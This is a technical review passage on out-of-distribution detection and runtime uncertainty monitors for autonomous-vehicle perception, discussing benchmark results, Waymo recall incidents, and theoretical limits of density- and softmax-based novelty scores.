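The monitor raises an alarm when the sum *S* passes a limit. With *r* = 0.3 and a limit of 1, a score of 0.9 triggers an alarm on the second frame, after 4 metres. A score of 0.5 takes six frames, or 12 metres. The effect of an isolated spike fades because the sum shrinks whenever the score is below *r*. This method suits hazards that produce extreme scores, but it still responds slowly to a dangerous object with a moderately high score.

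### Predicting failures a few seconds ahead

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) used a simple driving simulator to test how much warning a score can give. A small neural network, trained in sunny weather, steered a car around a track at 30 mph using only camera images. The test runs contained 265 failures, in which the car left the track, across three settings: extreme weather and darkness, milder weather, and sunny weather with networks that the researchers had deliberately made faulty.

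Grewal and colleagues measured uncertainty as the variance of the steering angles from repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout or from the members of a deep ensemble. They took the highest score in each window of about a second, fitted a curve to the scores from normal sunny driving, and set the threshold from the false alarm rate they were willing to accept in those conditions. They tried rates from 5 percent down to 0.001 percent. The ensembles did best at 0.1 percent, which would still mean 3.6 false alarms an hour with one-second windows.

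For comparison, they ran two older monitors, SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image regions that influence the network. The results, averaged over the three settings, were:

| Monitor | Failures predicted 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Share of alarms that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
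| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

The last column averages all three warning times. The ensembles predicted nearly all the failures one second ahead, but a car at 30 mph that brakes at 8 m/s² for that whole second is still moving at more than 5 m/s at the end. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier simulator studies in which three seconds' warning was enough to avoid a failure at this speed. At three seconds, both ensembles missed about one failure in six.

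The five-network ensemble predicted every failure in extreme weather three seconds ahead, but only 70 percent of failures in milder rain, fog and snow. This may be because its score rises as soon as the car enters a blizzard, but in light snow rises only when the car is already drifting off course.

The abstract's claim that the ensembles detect most failures without false alarms holds for the 50-network ensemble in extreme weather, but only 42 percent of the five-network ensemble's alarms there were correct. Failures were also far more common in these runs than they would be on a real road, so a larger share of the alarms would be false there.

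The ensembles ran fast enough. On a desktop computer, the five-network ensemble took 2.5 milliseconds per image and the 50-network ensemble took 17.7. However, each network was only 4.7 megabytes and processed images of 80 by 160 pixels. The alarms did not slow or stop the car, so the study measures whether a warning came in time for a fallback, not whether a fallback would have prevented the failure.

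### Hard thresholds and graded uncertainty

A hard threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. The system can instead pass the uncertainty to the planner, which can drive more carefully as the uncertainty grows.

Suppose the perception model estimates that an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, and the planner picks the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time, assuming a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s². If the planner uses the estimated distance unchanged, that speed is 16 m/s. It could instead subtract two standard deviations from the distance first. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the speed falls to about 15.1 m/s, with 5 metres to 13.6 m/s, and with 10 metres to 10.8 m/s. A hard threshold at 5 metres would let the car drive at 16 m/s when the standard deviation is 4.9 metres but trigger a full fallback when it is 5.1 metres. If the standard deviation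 hovered around 5 metres, the car would keep switching between the two.

Graded uncertainty therefore discards less information and reduces availability less than a threshold does. But the planner needs the uncertainty values themselves to be accurate, while a threshold only needs them to be in the right order. If the true standard deviation is 15 metres and the model reports 5, the car drives too fast and nothing triggers a fallback. Such a mistake is most likely on unfamiliar inputs. Graded uncertainty also can't help with objects the system fails to detect.

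A hard threshold is easier to defend in a safety case. Developers can count how often it catches a given fault, specify one response and test that response. With a continuous score, they have to show that the planner behaves safely at every level of uncertainty and with every combination of levels across objects.

A few fixed stages are a possible compromise. Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, propose separate thresholds for notifying the system, slowing the vehicle and moving to a safe state. Their score comes from a segmentation network that they run several times with dropout. For each pixel, they count how many of the *n* runs choose each class:

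*u* = 1 − exp(*m*/*n*) / Σᵢ exp(*vᵢ*/*n*)

Here *vᵢ* is the number of runs that choose class *i*, *m* is the largest *vᵢ*, and the sum covers only classes that at least one run chose. The score for the frame is the average over all pixels.

If all five runs label a pixel as road, *u* is 0. If one run labels it pavement instead, *u* rises to 0.35, and a second differing label raises it only to 0.45. Vogt and colleagues wanted a formula that plays down small disagreements and magnifies large ones, but theirs does nearly the opposite. The frame's score mostly reflects how many pixels have any disagreement.

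They trained the network on street scenes recorded either by day or in clear weather and checked whether frames with higher scores also had more errors. For the network trained on daytime scenes, the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly, was 0.68 by day and 0.77 at night. For the one trained on clear-weather scenes, it was 0.74 in clear weather, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. It is encouraging that the score was about as informative in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones. But a correlation of 0.7 leaves many frames out of order, and the paper doesn't report how many bad frames any threshold would catch. It also describes the method as guaranteeing the expected performance, which a correlation can't do. The team proposed the staged responses but did not test them on a vehicle.

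To save computing time, Vogt and colleagues also tried a rolling version that runs the network once per frame and compares the results of consecutive frames. This makes the score depend on movement. At 30 frames a second, the average score was 0.033 with a window of three frames and 0.065 with nine. At lower frame rates, the scene changes more between frames, and these averages rose as high as 0.058 and 0.118. A faster car should have the same effect, so a threshold chosen in city traffic might trigger constantly on a freeway.

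Waymo has adopted a simple graded response for construction zones. After several of its cars drove into such zones in spring 2026, the company changed the software so that a car slows down when it detects that it may be in one, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter one.

### From a novelty flag to a new safety case

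A novelty flag starts a slower process, which Hodge and colleagues say developers should plan before deployment. The plan should be an update strategy that defines what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the problem.

The car first has to record enough for an engineer to understand the flag. Useful records include the sensor data from several seconds before and after the flag, the score, the model's output, the software version and what the car did next. An engineer may not be able to interpret a single image of an odd shape without the frames recorded as the car approached it.

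The number of flags can quickly exceed what people can review. If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and raise one flag an hour, the fleet produces 10,000 flags a day. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them takes about 330 hours, which would require more than 40 full-time reviewers. Software can group similar flags so that people look at only a few from each group, but reviewers may then miss a rare and important case in a large group of harmless ones.

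Engineers then need to find the cause, because different causes need different remedies. Hodge and colleagues list several causes of changed inputs. A worn sensor mounting, which needs repair, can make the camera vibrate. One software module may send a temperature in Fahrenheit to another that expects Celsius, a bug that needs fixing. Rain may be heavier than the designers anticipated, in which case the ODD may be wrong. Retraining the model would be a poor remedy for any of these. It makes sense when the car meets something that belongs in its ODD but was missing from the training data.

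Esen and Liao describe this last case for their car park, where engineers collect images of animals and retrain the detector to recognise them. The team then has to test the new model and its monitor together on separate images, as after any retraining.

Changing the ODD can be much faster. On the day of the flood, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to exclude places and weather conditions where faster roads were more likely to flood. It decided on the recall four days later and was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. With a narrower ODD, the safety case no longer needs a claim about driving on flooded roads, but the developer has to show that the cars reliably avoid them.

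The construction zone events show how hard it can be to identify a cause. In its filing, Waymo reports six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo says the software in these seven cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If a car did recognise the zone and entered anyway, there was no perception error for a perception score to detect.

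Waymo restricted freeway driving, started updating its software on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25. The update was meant to make the software better at recognizing and prioritizing construction zones. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Claims Journal reports that the closed-lane events that led to the November recall involved no collisions or injuries, and that Waymo was still working on the remedy.

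Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are also examining whether a software update failed to stop Waymo cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix. A revised safety case therefore needs evidence that the fix works on new examples, including ones unlike the events that prompted it.

### What flag rates can show

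Developers can also use flags to test the assumptions in a safety case. Suppose the case assumes that a car meets an unmapped lane closure no more than once every 10,000 kilometres. Over 100,000 kilometres, the fleet should meet at most ten on average. If reviewers confirm 20 closures among the flagged events, the assumption is probably wrong, because a true average of ten would produce 20 or more in only about one in 290 stretches of that length. The developer can then revise the case before anyone has been hurt.

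If one car in a hundred produces half of the flags, it probably has a faulty camera. If the flag rate drops on the day of a software update, the new model may be producing lower scores for the same inputs. Engineers can check this by running the old and new versions on the same recordings.

A low flag rate is much weaker evidence than a high one. If a fleet drives 100,000 kilometres without a flag and the monitor catches every novel object, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that such objects appear at most once every 33,000 kilometres. If the monitor catches only a fifth of them, the developer can claim only that they appear at most once every 6,700 kilometres. Nobody knows what share the monitor catches of objects that nobody has thought of, and if it cannot detect a certain kind of object, it will not flag any, however many the cars meet.

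Developers can look for what the monitor misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged frames, but finding rare objects this way takes very large samples. If 3,000 sampled frames contain nothing new, up to 0.1 percent of unflagged frames could still contain something new, which at 30 frames a second is nearly two a minute. Hard braking, calls for remote assistance and reports from road workers are often better places to look, because they don't depend on the monitor's score.

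## Where do the scores go wrong in practice?

A monitor can't flag a new object if the object's score stays low. In their critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues studied when this happens in image classifiers and tested the usual remedies. They argue that current scores measure the wrong thing. A feature score rises when an input's features are unusual, and an output score rises when the model's prediction is uncertain, but an input from a different distribution may have ordinary features and get a confident label. Their test images are mostly everyday photographs, so the error rates don't apply to a car, but the causes probably do, because a car's perception model is also trained on a fixed list of classes.

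### Features the network never learned

A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart, so it may not learn features that would distinguish other objects from them. Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Similarly, a network trained to tell road from cars and people may have no feature that distinguishes wet asphalt from a dark tarpaulin.

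Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD (classes outside the standard thousand), Textures (patterned surfaces) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each pairing of network and image set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the features of both. Developers of a real monitor can't do this because they don't have the unfamiliar images. On the harder sets, even the oracle couldn't clearly separate the two kinds. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature score, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

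Even when the features capture the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, a distance score can fail to show it. Suppose an image has 768 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a familiar image from the average is then about 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. An unfamiliar object that shifts one feature by 4 standard deviations adds only about 16, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation. If the monitor used only the 32 most relevant features, the standard deviation of the squared distance would be 8, and the same increase would be twice that.

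Li and colleagues tested this by keeping only the feature directions that worked best for each set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose the directions, and the choice didn't transfer to other sets. For one network, the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A developer who tunes a monitor on fallen cargo could therefore make it worse at detecting animals.

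### Unsure about the familiar, confident about the strange

Output scores depend on the same features, so they fail on the same overlaps. They also reject familiar images that are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier that must choose one label should have high uncertainty. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, output scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A street scene with a cyclist pushing a bicycle could likewise be ambiguous between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" even though it contains nothing new.

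The opposite error, accepting an input that should be rejected, is more dangerous. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. An ImageNet network was often very confident about pictures of striped surfaces, which belong to none of its classes. On these pictures, all the output scores did about as well as chance.

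Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on all three sets of unfamiliar images, for which the networks have no correct label. They set the threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the softmax score accepted 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar images, and the maximum logit, entropy and energy each accepted over 60 percent. Changing the score sometimes helped. For one standard network, switching from the softmax score to the maximum logit cut the acceptance rate on Textures from 66.2 to 54.4 percent, but raised it on ImageNet-OOD from 77.4 to 80.4 percent.

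### Remedies that help on some data

Combining the two families would help if they failed on different images. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis and softmax scores on the same scale and added them. The sum was better than either score alone for some networks on Textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate combination, was no more consistent.

Another remedy is outlier exposure, in which engineers add training images that belong to none of the classes and train the network to assign them equal probability for every label. In tests with a CIFAR-10 network, this improved the detection of most kinds of new image, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the added photographs. However, classification accuracy fell by over 10 percent on familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as noisy images or photographs from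 another collection.

Engineers can also give the network an extra label for "unknown". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, because they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The method therefore needs training examples that resemble the unfamiliar inputs that will appear in use. Li and colleagues say this is unrealistic in autonomous driving, for example, because those inputs differ each time.

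Their case against Bayesian methods and ensembles is less conclusive. These methods measure how much the possible models disagree. They argue that unlimited familiar data would make the model's weights certain and remove this disagreement, even though unfamiliar objects would still exist. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, a Bayesian classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar objects as its training set grew, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network. But only its last layer was Bayesian, so all the possible models shared the same features. The members of a deep ensemble can learn different features and may keep disagreeing about a strange image however much familiar data they share. In the driving simulator of Grewal and colleagues, ensembles predicted nearly all failures one second ahead.

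### House numbers more probable than dogs

Density models, which learn what familiar images look like without sorting them into classes, can also go wrong by assigning a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and tested it on the house numbers in SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference in favour of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits per image.

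Two other types of generative model made the same mistake, and stopping the training early didn't prevent it. A flow trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than new pictures of clothing. However, the effect wasn't symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers didn't give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than new pictures of house numbers.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some blame errors in the estimated density, while others point out that the likelihood depends mostly on low-level features, which are similar across data sets. Researchers have proposed many fixes. A likelihood ratio compares the likelihood with the likelihood under a second model. WAIC uses several trained density models and penalises disagreement between them. A typicality test checks whether the likelihood is close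 to its usual value, so an unusually high likelihood also counts as suspicious.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, collected the AUROC of several such scores, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data:

| Score | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood (diffusion model) | 0.091 | 0.521 |
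| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 | 0.520 |
| WAIC | 0.143 | 0.532 |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.548 |
| Density of states (typicality of several statistics) | 0.955 | 0.571 |

An AUROC of 0.091 is far worse than guessing. Reversing the score would fix this case but make others worse. For a model trained on celebrity faces, the plain likelihood detects CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.814, which reversal would reduce to 0.186. The last two repairs work on house numbers, but none of the scores is much better than guessing on CIFAR-100, which has new classes but photographs in the same style as the training images.

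In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method rather than just a fix. The poor results in the table don't refute them, because the ratio depends on which second model is used. But a developer has to choose that model before knowing what the car will meet.

Better generative models haven't solved the problem either. Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on celebrity faces and found that the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 eventually fell as the flows fitted the faces better. They also tested a modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet. It detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It could often rebuild noisy pictures of textures accurately without having trained on them, so a monitor that relies on reconstruction error would accept such pictures.

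### Detecting a change or coping with it

A car should reject unfamiliar objects but still recognise pedestrians in the rain. These aims conflict when both depend on the same output. Engineers deliberately make classifiers insensitive to changes in appearance, so a classifier's confidence is a poor signal that the appearance has changed, as Li and colleagues point out. Training the network to give low confidence on strange images instead may also lower its confidence on familiar objects in bad weather.

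Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, express the conflict as a lower limit on the error for familiar classes with a changed appearance:

error ≥ *C* − √2 · E[√(*L* − log *K*)] − 2*d*

Here *C* is a constant, *K* is the number of classes, *L* is the detection loss on unfamiliar images and E denotes its average. The loss reaches its minimum, log *K*, when the network gives every class the same probability. As training reduces *L* towards this minimum, the middle term shrinks and the lower limit on the error rises. The last term, *d*, measures how differently networks can behave on the two kinds of image. If they can treat rain and unknown objects very differently, *d* is large and the formula no longer rules out a low error. Zhang and colleagues argue that *d* is often limited because some unknown objects closely resemble known ones.

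They tested CIFAR-10 networks on noisy versions of familiar images and on several sets of unfamiliar ones, with thresholds that accept 95 percent of ordinary familiar images:

| Training and score | Accuracy on noisy images | Unfamiliar images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, softmax | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure, softmax | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Extra energy training, energy | 79.0% | 3.6% |
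| Zhang and colleagues' method | 88.0% | 5.9% |

The increase in error on noisy images depends on the strength of the penalty used in energy training. In separate runs, a light penalty reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 20.6 to 13.5 percent, while the error on noisy images rose only from 9.6 to 10.3 percent. A penalty a hundred times stronger reduced acceptance to 6.1 percent but raised the error to 24.4 percent.

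The method in the last row separates the two aims by using a Dirichlet distribution, which can express a lack of evidence without changing the class probabilities. Zhang and colleagues train the network to spread out this distribution on unfamiliar images while leaving the class probabilities nearly unchanged. The spread is the detection score, and the probabilities still determine the label.

This worked well on small images, but on a 200-class subset of ImageNet the method accepted 49.1 percent of unfamiliar images. The maximum logit, with no extra training, accepted 51.6 percent. The method also needs unfamiliar images for training. The accuracy figures include every noisy image, whether or not a monitor would accept it, so they don't show how many correct outputs the monitor would reject in bad weather.

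Some changes in appearance do call for rejection. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) uses the common division for driving, in which the model should handle fog and snow but reject an unfamiliar object such as a bear. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues against this division because changes in appearance range from harmless to severe enough to make the task impossible. A car should keep working in thin mist, but it should reject the image if mud covers half the lens, because the mud may completely hide a pedestrian.

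### Do larger models help?

Large-scale pre-training gives a network more features, including some that its final task doesn't need. Li and colleagues agree that this helps, but found that the improvement is slow. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled internet images, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percent. The best ordinary score did worse than the oracle for every network they tested.

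Barkley and colleagues are more optimistic. They used the newer DINOv3 with its weights unchanged and measured the Mahalanobis distance from a single group of familiar features, without class labels. With the largest version they tested, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was 0.970, compared with 0.571 for the best score in the table of likelihood repairs. On two harder sets of new classes, tested against 200 ImageNet classes, it was 0.865 and 0.908, up from 0.714 and 0.700 with the smallest version. A more complicated score did no better on average with the largest version, so the quality of the features mattered more than the scoring formula.

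A class that is new to the classifier may not be new to a pre-trained network. Li and colleagues saw detection improve suddenly in networks whose pre-training data included ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. This can help a car, since a network pre-trained on images of deer may be able to flag them. But the improvement isn't evidence that the network can detect objects that were also missing from its pre-training data. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 still does poorly on certain categories, and suggests that they may be rare in its pre-training data.

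Mistakes in a benchmark can also make scores look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper nevertheless describes its findings as compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who used clean benchmarks.

### Are narrow domains easier?

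It seems reasonable that a monitor would detect anomalies more easily in a car park than in a whole city. Industrial anomaly detection, where tests often use one kind of product at a time, offers some support for this. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025), a study of anomaly detection with pre-trained networks, reports image-level AUROCs of 99.5 to 99.85 percent with DINOv3.

However, a network trained only on a narrow domain can be worse at detecting images from outside it. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight such domains, including satellite images, tissue samples and rocks. If every training image is a satellite image, the features that distinguish satellite images from other images don't help predict the labels, so training tends to suppress them. When trained on satellite images, one network with 2,048 features effectively used only about eight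 independent directions, roughly one per class. Standard scores sometimes accepted more than half of the images from completely different domains.

Using a broadly trained network instead solves only part of the problem. DINOv2 accepted just 1.09 percent of images from other domains but 81.21 percent of images from new classes within the same domain. In a car park, such a monitor might easily detect an image of a warehouse but miss an unknown animal between the parked cars. Yang and colleagues therefore use DINOv2 as a teacher during training, so that the smaller network keeps features that aren't needed for the labels. This lowered the acceptance rate for out-of-domain images by 11 to 13 percentage points on average for three distance-based scores, with no extra computing during operation.

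The runway detector in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* also had a narrow domain, but its three monitors together missed about half of the detector's errors and rejected many correct outputs.

### Current results on road scenes

Street-scene benchmarks come closer to what a car needs. Fishyscapes Static contains artificially inserted objects, and Fishyscapes Lost & Found contains real obstacles. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for larger anomalies anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road. The networks usually learn the 19 Cityscapes classes, and the monitor has to find the pixels that belong to none of them.

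The false alarm figure here is the share of familiar pixels that the monitor flags when it catches 95 percent of the anomalous ones. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, how many of the flagged pixels really are anomalous. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists these results for Fishyscapes:

| Score | Static: false alarms | Static: average precision | Lost & Found: false alarms | Lost & Found: average precision |
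| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 23.3% | 26.8% | 10.4% | 40.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.7% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 56.6% |
| Standardised maximum logit | 12.1% | 66.7% | 33.5% | 22.7% |
| RPL, which uses outlier exposure | 0.9% | 92.5% | 2.5% | 70.6% |

The standardised maximum logit has more than twice the average precision of the Mahalanobis distance on the inserted objects in Static, but less than half on the real objects in Lost & Found. A developer who chose between them using only Static would pick the worse score for Lost & Found. RPL is the best on both, but the table doesn't show whether its extra training makes the network worse at labelling ordinary road users in rain or fog.

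The softmax score's AUROC of 93 percent on Static looks much better than its average precision of 27 percent because anomalies cover so little of the image. If they cover 1 percent of the pixels, and a monitor catches 95 percent of those with a false alarm rate of 23.3 percent, only 4 percent of the pixels it flags are anomalous. At RPL's false alarm rate of 0.85 percent, 53 percent of the flagged pixels are anomalous.

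Newer methods use vision-language models and need less special training. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that needs neither retraining nor outlier exposure. It searches only the area around the road and reaches an average precision of 92.8 percent with 2.9 percent false alarms on the larger anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan, but a version of RPL is still better on the small obstacles. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 2.3 percent false alarms on Static, but an AUROC only 0.4 percentage points above that of the method it builds on.

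A car that drives somewhere new meets unfamiliar streets as well as unfamiliar objects. *SAFe* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, ISSU, which can test for this because it evaluates networks trained on its own images separately from those trained on Cityscapes. The lidar recordings of Yan and colleagues also combined new places with new objects, and their best model's false alarm rate was more than ten times that of the best camera methods on Fishyscapes Static and the larger anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan. Lidar points and camera pixels aren't directly comparable, but the difference gives an idea of how much harder the combination can be.

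## Can any score formula be trusted in principle?

Mathematical results show that some of the failures on benchmarks would remain even with better-engineered networks. No formula built only from familiar data can rank every kind of new input correctly, so anyone who trusts a score also trusts an assumption about what the new inputs will be like. A score provably works under some assumptions, but it is difficult to find one of these that holds on the road.

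### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose an image's brightness is a number *x* between 0 and 1, and familiar images have density 2*x*. The density is 1.8 at *x* = 0.9 and 0.2 at *x* = 0.1, so a monitor that rejects low densities would reject the darker image first.

If the software stores *x*² instead, every value has a density of exactly 1, so density no longer ranks the images. This happens because *x*² is the variable's cumulative distribution function, the share of familiar images that are no brighter than *x*. If the software stores *x*⁴, the dark image has a density of 50 and the bright one about 0.62, which reverses the order. Neither transformation loses information, because taking a root recovers *x*. The ranking changes because density is probability per unit of length, and each transformation changes lengths by different amounts at different values of *x*.

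*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that density scores depend on the choice of coordinates. For any density that is positive throughout a convex region, and any continuous positive score that stays above some fixed minimum, some invertible change of coordinates makes the new density equal to that score. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal and an anomalous input without changing the overall distribution. The proofs assume a perfect density model, so more training data wouldn't help. Typicality tests fail too, because they also use the density.

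Images can end up in coordinates that mislead a monitor without anyone intending it, because cameras apply brightness curves and software reduces resolution for reasons unrelated to anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the black shades fill a thousand times as much of the colour space as white does, so black and white have the same density, and a perfect density model flags only the grey. The model's output is mathematically correct, since the grey is the rarest colour, but density doesn't match what people would mean by an anomaly here.

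The argument doesn't cover inputs with a density of exactly zero, because that density stays zero in any smooth coordinates. It therefore wouldn't apply to a monitor that could recognise such impossible inputs. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise gives every image some density.

Distances have a similar problem. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes OOD detection in general as rejecting any input dissimilar to the training set. Somebody has to choose how to measure similarity, and different measures rank the same inputs differently.

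### The optimal score needs a second density

If a developer knew the densities of both familiar and novel inputs, the best score would be their ratio, *p*_new(*x*)/*p*_familiar(*x*). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, no other score detects more novel inputs at the same false alarm rate, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. The ratio also solves the coordinate problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But the developer has data only for familiar inputs, so *p*_new is unknown.

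Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with familiar data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel data from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is exp(2*x* − 2), which rises steadily with *x*, so the best monitor rejects everything above a cut-off. A density monitor also rejects very low values, which wastes half of its false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the two monitors compare as follows:

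| Monitor | Novel data around 2 caught | Novel data around −2 caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio for novel data around 2 (rejects *x* > 1.64) | 63.9% | 0.01% |
| Density of familiar data (rejects *x* < −1.96 and *x* > 1.96) | 51.6% | 51.6% |

A worse density model can even be a better detector. If the developer gives the model of the familiar data a mean below 0, the model fits that data less well, but its score rises with *x* over more of the range. As the model's mean moves towards minus infinity, the AUROC for novel data around 2 increases from 0.855 towards the optimum of 0.921. Relying on this is dangerous because, as the last column of the table shows, a monitor tuned to one kind of novelty can be nearly unable to detect another.

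A density score is itself a ratio, with the unknown density of novel inputs assumed to be uniform. But whether a density is uniform depends on the coordinates used. For example, inputs that are uniform in brightness aren't uniform in squared brightness. The choice of coordinates is therefore an unstated guess about how novel inputs are distributed.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier proof that every single-number score has blind spots. If different inputs can have the same score, some changed distribution of inputs produces the same distribution of scores as the familiar data. The monitor then rejects the changed inputs no more often than familiar ones. For example, a score based on average brightness can't detect upside-down photographs of roads. However, the proof constructs the changed distribution by altering how often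 familiar inputs occur, so it doesn't show that any particular unknown object will escape detection.

### Confidence far from the data

Output scores don't estimate a density, but they also have a provable weakness. Many perception networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate along the line, and the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit.

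Suppose the two logits of a two-class network are 0.5*a* and 0.3*a* at distance *a*. The larger softmax probability is 0.55 at a distance of 1, 0.88 at 10 and 0.99995 at 50. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 just means that the network reaches the same confidence at ten times the distance. The maximum logit and the energy score don't help either, because the largest logit keeps growing with distance, and a larger logit makes the input look more familiar under both scores.

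The theorem holds for almost every direction. It requires that no region has two classes whose logits change in exactly the same way, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also requires that inputs can be arbitrarily large. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It is more relevant to other numerical inputs, such as a distance given in millimetres instead of metres because of a software fault.

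This kind of overconfidence is avoidable. In a radial basis function network, each training example's contribution to the logits shrinks with its distance from the input. When an input is far from all the examples, the contributions are close to zero, so every class gets nearly the same probability.

### When familiar data is enough

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether any training procedure could learn to detect novel inputs from familiar data alone. They call the problem learnable if, as the amount of familiar data grows, some procedure's expected error approaches that of the best detector it can choose from. The same procedure must do this for every combination of familiar and novel data in an agreed set. If that set contains every possible combination, the problem is not learnable, except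 in the trivial case where there is only one detector to choose from.

One reason to doubt any score formula is that familiar and novel inputs can overlap. Suppose a grey shape in fog has a density of 1 among familiar inputs and 4 among novel ones. If a tenth of all inputs are novel, the shape is more likely to be familiar (0.9 × 1 against 0.1 × 4), and the monitor should accept it. If half are novel, the monitor should reject it. The training data contains no information about what share of inputs will be novel.

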